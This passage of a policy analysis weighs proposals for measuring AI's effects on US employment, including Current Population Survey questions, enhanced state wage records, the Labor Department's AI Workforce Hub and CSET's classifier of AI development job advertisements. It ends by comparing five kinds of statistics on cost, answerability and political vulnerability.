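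The answers would give good national figures but poor ones for single occupations. Each respondent represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 two decades ago, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report to the Appropriations Committees* (2026), which sets out plans to modernize the survey. At that rate, the country's 376,200 paralegal jobs would correspond to about 107 respondents. If half of them said they used AI, the 95% margin of error would be more than nine percentage points either way. Combining several months would help, but less than it seems, because each household takes part for eight months, so many of the answers would come from the same people.

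The survey's response rate has fallen from just over 90% to under 70% in 15 years, and the BLS plans to let people answer online. People sometimes answer differently on a screen than to an interviewer, so the switch alone could cause a jump in reported AI use. To measure such effects, the agency wants to run the online version alongside the existing survey for about 18 months. Adding three questions is cheap only if there is also money to keep the survey itself reliable. The whole plan would cost about $60 million a year, more than seven times what the green jobs program did.

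FAI would add a longer set of questions once a year. One would ask whether AI has changed the size of the respondent's immediate team. The answers could show how common such changes are, but not how many jobs they involve. If a team of six loses one member, all five who remain could truthfully answer "decreased", and an analyst who added up the answers would count five lost jobs instead of one.

The third set of questions is for the new youth group of the National Longitudinal Survey, which the BLS will start interviewing in 2027. They cover how often people use AI, what their employer or school thinks of it, and whether it has changed their tasks. Because the survey returns to the same people, it could show whether those who start using AI early end up in different occupations or earn more. FAI points out that testing is already under way in 2026, so any new questions have to be added soon.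 One of FAI's draft questions needs work because students can say that AI will have "no effect" on their job prospects, but workers can choose only "improve", "worsen" or "don't know", so the two groups' answers won't be comparable.

### Should employers count hires and layoffs due to AI?

FAI opposes the senators' plan for JOLTS. Employers report only totals on the form, such as how many people they hired that month. Reporting an occupation and a wage for each person would be far more work, and some employers might stop responding. Only about 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month, too few for reliable figures on most occupations even if they all cooperated.

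In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, eleven recommendations that the Economic Innovation Group published in June 2026, Goldschlag agrees about occupations but would still add questions about AI. The simplest is whether the employer uses it. The BLS could then publish hires, layoffs and resignations separately for employers that use AI and those that don't. Employers could also report how many hires and departures were due to AI, which would give a number of jobs. The Census Bureau's business survey doesn't provide one.

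The first question seems worth its small cost, as long as nobody treats the difference between the two groups as the effect of AI, since companies may adopt AI while they are expanding or restructuring for other reasons. The second question would raise the same problem as the insurer's 100 layoffs, which had two causes, and Goldschlag gives a good reason to expect the answers to get worse over time. In the first months after buying an AI tool, a manager can still remember how the office ran without it. A few years later, the company may have retrained its staff and changed its products because of the tool, and no one can say how many people it would employ without it. Goldschlag therefore considers such questions useful only for a while. A statistical agency would be starting a series that it expected to become less accurate as more employers adopted AI.

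### Occupations in tax records

Both think tanks would rather get data on occupations from the wage records that employers file every quarter with state unemployment insurance agencies. These records cover about 98.5% of civilian wage and salary employment, according to the America First Policy Institute's *State Model Policy*. In most states, they include each worker's name, Social Security number and pay, but not occupation. Records that also include details such as occupation, hours and place of work are called enhanced wage records.

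If every state collected workers' occupations, a drop in paralegal employment would show up within a few quarters, instead of being spread over the three years of data used for current estimates. The figures would also show whether employment fell because of fewer hires or more departures, which existing data by occupation don't. For the hypothetical law firm, they would show that it had ten paralegals in one quarter, then lost one and didn't hire a replacement. They wouldn't show whether AI was the reason, but nobody would have to guess at a reason to fill in the form.

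Adding a box for occupation to wage records is easier than getting employers to fill it in correctly. For *The case for enhanced wage records*, Evermore and Raderman (2026) interviewed state officials, who often mentioned "top-coding", in which an employer gives everyone the same code. A hospital might list its nurses and cleaners as doctors. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Enhancing UI Wage Records* (2014) had already found that employers often don't understand the distinctions between official occupations. Correcting the codes can also make the data misleading. If a law firm first codes all 15 of its staff as lawyers and later moves ten of them to the paralegal code, the records will show ten fewer lawyers and ten more paralegals, although nobody has changed jobs. Some states are considering asking for job titles instead and having software assign the codes, which seems better because employers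 know their own titles.

Coverage is another obstacle. The America First Policy Institute says about half the states collect some of the extra fields, but that may be an overestimate. Evermore and Raderman contacted states that another organization had listed as adopters, and officials in six of the 16 that replied said their collection was limited or didn't exist. Alaska has recorded occupations since the 1980s, and Washington State now requires them. State officials often named money as a key barrier, and federal funding for the state agencies has fallen by a third since the mid-2000s, adjusted for inflation. The federal government can't order the change through the BLS, because the records belong to the states. Congress could require the extra fields by law or pay for them, and a House draft budget for 2027 recommends that the Labor Department at least write common standards.

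Goldschlag suggests a second method that doesn't depend on the states. Americans write their occupation on their federal tax returns, and researchers have converted many of these entries into official codes. The Census Bureau could match these codes to its wage records. But a taxpayer enters only one occupation a year, so someone who was a paralegal until June and a shop assistant afterward would have the wrong code for half the year.

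Neither route covers every worker. Wage records leave out independent contractors, and AI may push more people into that kind of work. For this reason, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center asked at the July hearing for a faster measure of new one-person businesses.

Occupation codes also hide some of the change. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* describes biomechatronics technicians, who maintain automated equipment in drug factories and have no code of their own, and electricians who install home batteries and need skills that O\*NET doesn't list for electricians. Wage records would count the technicians under an older occupation and show no change in the electricians' work. Brookings suggests an experimental series on new kinds of jobs, drawn from online job advertisements and separate from the main statistics. That would let an agency try out a category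 without committing to keep it for a decade.

### A monthly report on tasks

The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) identifies the lack of data on tasks as one of the most important gaps. Official statistics record who works where and for how much, but contain little about which parts of the work people do and which they leave to machines. O\*NET's lists of tasks change slowly. According to the report, firms probably can't supply this information, and agencies will probably need to ask employees. The report describes a possible future "task report", published as regularly as the monthly jobs report, that would show how work was shifting between people and technology.

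The worker survey by Bick and colleagues, which asks people about the ten main activities of their occupation, comes closest to a trial run of a full task report. A full report would need a much larger sample. It would also need to use the same list of tasks every year, so that a change in the list couldn't be mistaken for an increase in AI use.

The National Academies also describe a legal obstacle that most of the other proposals omit. The BLS and the Census Bureau keep separate lists of American businesses, because the Census Bureau's list contains federal tax information that it may not share with the BLS. The two lists differ considerably in how much business activity they record in particular industries and places. Under the AI DATA Act, the two departments would have to "overlay" Census data on firms' AI use with BLS data on hiring, but only "to the extent practicable", and the bill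 doesn't change the rules on tax information. The report could therefore compare whole industries but might not show what happened at the firms that adopted AI.

The Census Bureau doesn't need a new law to link its survey answers on AI use to its wage records, which match workers to employers. Beech says that the two are not linked, while the National Academies say that researchers have joined one of the bureau's technology surveys to such records. Both can be right if researchers have linked them for single studies but the bureau doesn't regularly publish statistics from the linked data. Goldschlag proposes linking them routinely to report hires and departures at firms that use AI, by industry, area and eventually occupation. These figures would be better evidence than exposure scores because they would come from firms known to use AI.

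### The AI Workforce Hub

The Labor Department has its own project, the AI Workforce Hub, which the White House called for in July 2025. It is supposed to combine government and company data on AI's effects on work, with help from the BLS and the Census Bureau. FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (late April 2026) reports that the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, expected to open it in "the coming months" and hoped it would be "the central source of truth" on the subject.

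The AI Workforce Hub appears to have launched only in part. That spring, GovCIO Media's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI* described a resource hub with training materials. But in July, the U.S. Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page still described the research side as something that "will be an R&D lab". In September, Brookings wrote that the department was still setting it up.

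The official page lists 41 partner organizations that have promised to share data or insights, including Microsoft, Walmart, LinkedIn and the job site Indeed. In late August, the acting labor secretary, Keith Sonderling, said the department had signed memorandums with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, among others, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*. The list of 41 doesn't include Anthropic, whose records the BLS used in its exposure categories, or ADP, whose payroll data showed the gap among young workers. It also includes no labor unions, although Stockton called them a "really important stakeholder".

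These companies have information that no survey could collect, such as what people ask AI to do and which jobs employers are advertising this week. But many sell AI, so they have a stake in the research findings. They can also choose what data to share, and Goldschlag warns that a company may stop producing data whenever it no longer pays, so an official series that depended on one company could end without notice.

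The hub also needs some distance from the department's leaders. Sonderling told Axios that he expects AI to do more to help workers and create jobs than to replace them. He may be right, but having made that prediction gives him a stake in the results of a project he oversees. Trust in the department's figures was already weak. President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in summer 2025 and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the data. Sonderling says that many people no longer trust the agency, though he blames a large revision to job growth under President Biden. The Senate confirmed a longtime BLS economist, Brett Matsumoto, as commissioner in August 2026. It would help if the commissioner's staff, rather than the secretary's, chose the hub's definitions and publication dates.

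Sonderling has promised to publish the findings, but outsiders can't check them without some access to the data. Companies have good reasons to protect their customers' conversations, so full release is unlikely. The department could instead let approved researchers work with the data in a secure setting, as the Census Bureau does with its confidential records. FAI would also like the hub to set common standards for usage data. That would make it easier to tell whether two companies' figures differ because of their users or their methods.

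### Counting only the people who build AI

The narrowest proposal comes from CSET, a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, and leaves out nearly everyone AI affects. CSET criticizes the phrase "AI workforce" for mixing people who build AI, people who use it and people whose tasks it could change. It counts only "AI development jobs", which contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems and require knowledge specific to AI. This includes a project manager on a team building an AI model but excludes a database administrator who keeps the company's servers running.

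This is a clearer boundary than "AI-affected", and it suits a government that wants to know whether it has enough engineers. Official occupational categories are too broad to draw it, so CSET trained a classifier on 448 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2024. The classifier was right 91.67% of the time on test data.

That accuracy is less impressive for a rare category. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 advertisements are for AI development jobs, and the classifier is equally accurate on those and the rest. It would find about 92 of the 100 but also wrongly count about 825 of the other 9,900, so roughly nine in ten of the advertisements it counted would be errors. The real classifier may make fewer such mistakes, but overall accuracy can't show that. Advertisements are also an imperfect guide to jobs, since employers fill some posts without advertising and advertise others they never fill.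 CSET itself treats the result as a measure of demand, and does not address the paralegals and claims assistants Congress is worried about.

### Comparing the options

The proposals amount to five kinds of statistics. The table rates each on how clear its boundary is, whether respondents can answer, whether results are comparable over time, cost, and political vulnerability. Political vulnerability means how easily people could ridicule the figure, misuse it or pressure the agency to change it.

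| What to count | Boundary | Answerability | Comparability | Cost | Political vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of AI-affected jobs | Disputed | Depends on the definition | Poor | Low from existing scores, high from a new survey | High |
| Exposure by occupation | Depends on raters and weights | No respondents needed | Fair for rankings, poor for totals | Low | Medium |
| Use by task | Fairly clear with good examples | Good for workers, weaker for managers | Fair if the wording stays the same | Medium | Low to medium |
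| Flows by occupation | Clear, but misses new kinds of jobs | Good if employers can give job titles | Good once coding settles | High at first, then low | Low |
| Stated causes | Unclear when causes mix | Poor | Poor, and likely to get worse | Low to medium | High |

Agencies should count flows by occupation first. The data come from records employers already keep, and they would be useful even if AI mattered less than people expect, because they would also capture the effects of a recession, a trade shock or another technology. But they contain no information about AI, so they can't be used alone to answer Congress's question.

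Data on which tasks workers use AI for would provide some of the missing evidence about AI's effect on jobs. If paralegal hiring fell most in states where paralegals had handed research to AI, that would be better evidence of an effect than a fall in hiring or a rise in AI use alone, though other explanations would still need to be ruled out. A survey of AI use is also harder to ridicule than the green jobs count, because respondents describe their own work and the agency doesn't have to label anyone's job.

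Exposure scores cost little to produce, and the BLS already publishes a version of them. Publishing them as a separate file that researchers can link to the employment data does the least harm. When better ratings come along, researchers can recalculate past years without changing the employment figures.

Employers' stated reasons for job cuts are the most problematic measure, because employers often can't know whether AI was the cause and have reasons to slant their answers. Their answers are still of some interest, though, and layoff notices are one of the few sources that identify particular events. An agency could ask about AI as one of several contributing causes and publish the answers as employers' explanations, without adding them up into a count of jobs lost to AI.

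### The case for a single number

A supporter of a headline total could reply that people will quote one even if agencies don't publish it. Goldschlag found estimates of the share of American businesses using AI in 2025 ranging from 9% to 78%. Reporters have already added up the jobs in a list of examples from the BLS, and a private firm's tally of announced layoffs makes the news every month. An official figure with published rules would be better than any of these. The unemployment rate also depends on debatable choices, such as leaving out people who have given up looking for work, yet it is useful because its rules stay much the same. Congress may also be more willing to fund a number it can understand than a dozen tables.

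This is a good argument for having a headline figure, but a weak one for using a total of AI-affected jobs. The unemployment rate relies on things people know about themselves, such as whether they worked last week or looked for a job. It also measures one condition, so a rise is nearly always bad news. A total of AI-affected jobs would combine very different conditions. Suppose 100 paralegals in a town use AI in the first year, and in the second year their employers lay off 40 of them because of it. If the count includes both jobs that use AI and jobs lost to it, the total is 100 in both years and doesn't reflect the layoffs.

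An agency could instead choose a headline figure that measures one thing and is named for it, such as the share of workers who used AI for their job in the past week. Survey respondents can answer that question, and the agency could publish the figure with the monthly jobs report. Others could still publish worse estimates of jobs lost to AI, and the agency would have to accept being asked why it has no estimate of its own.
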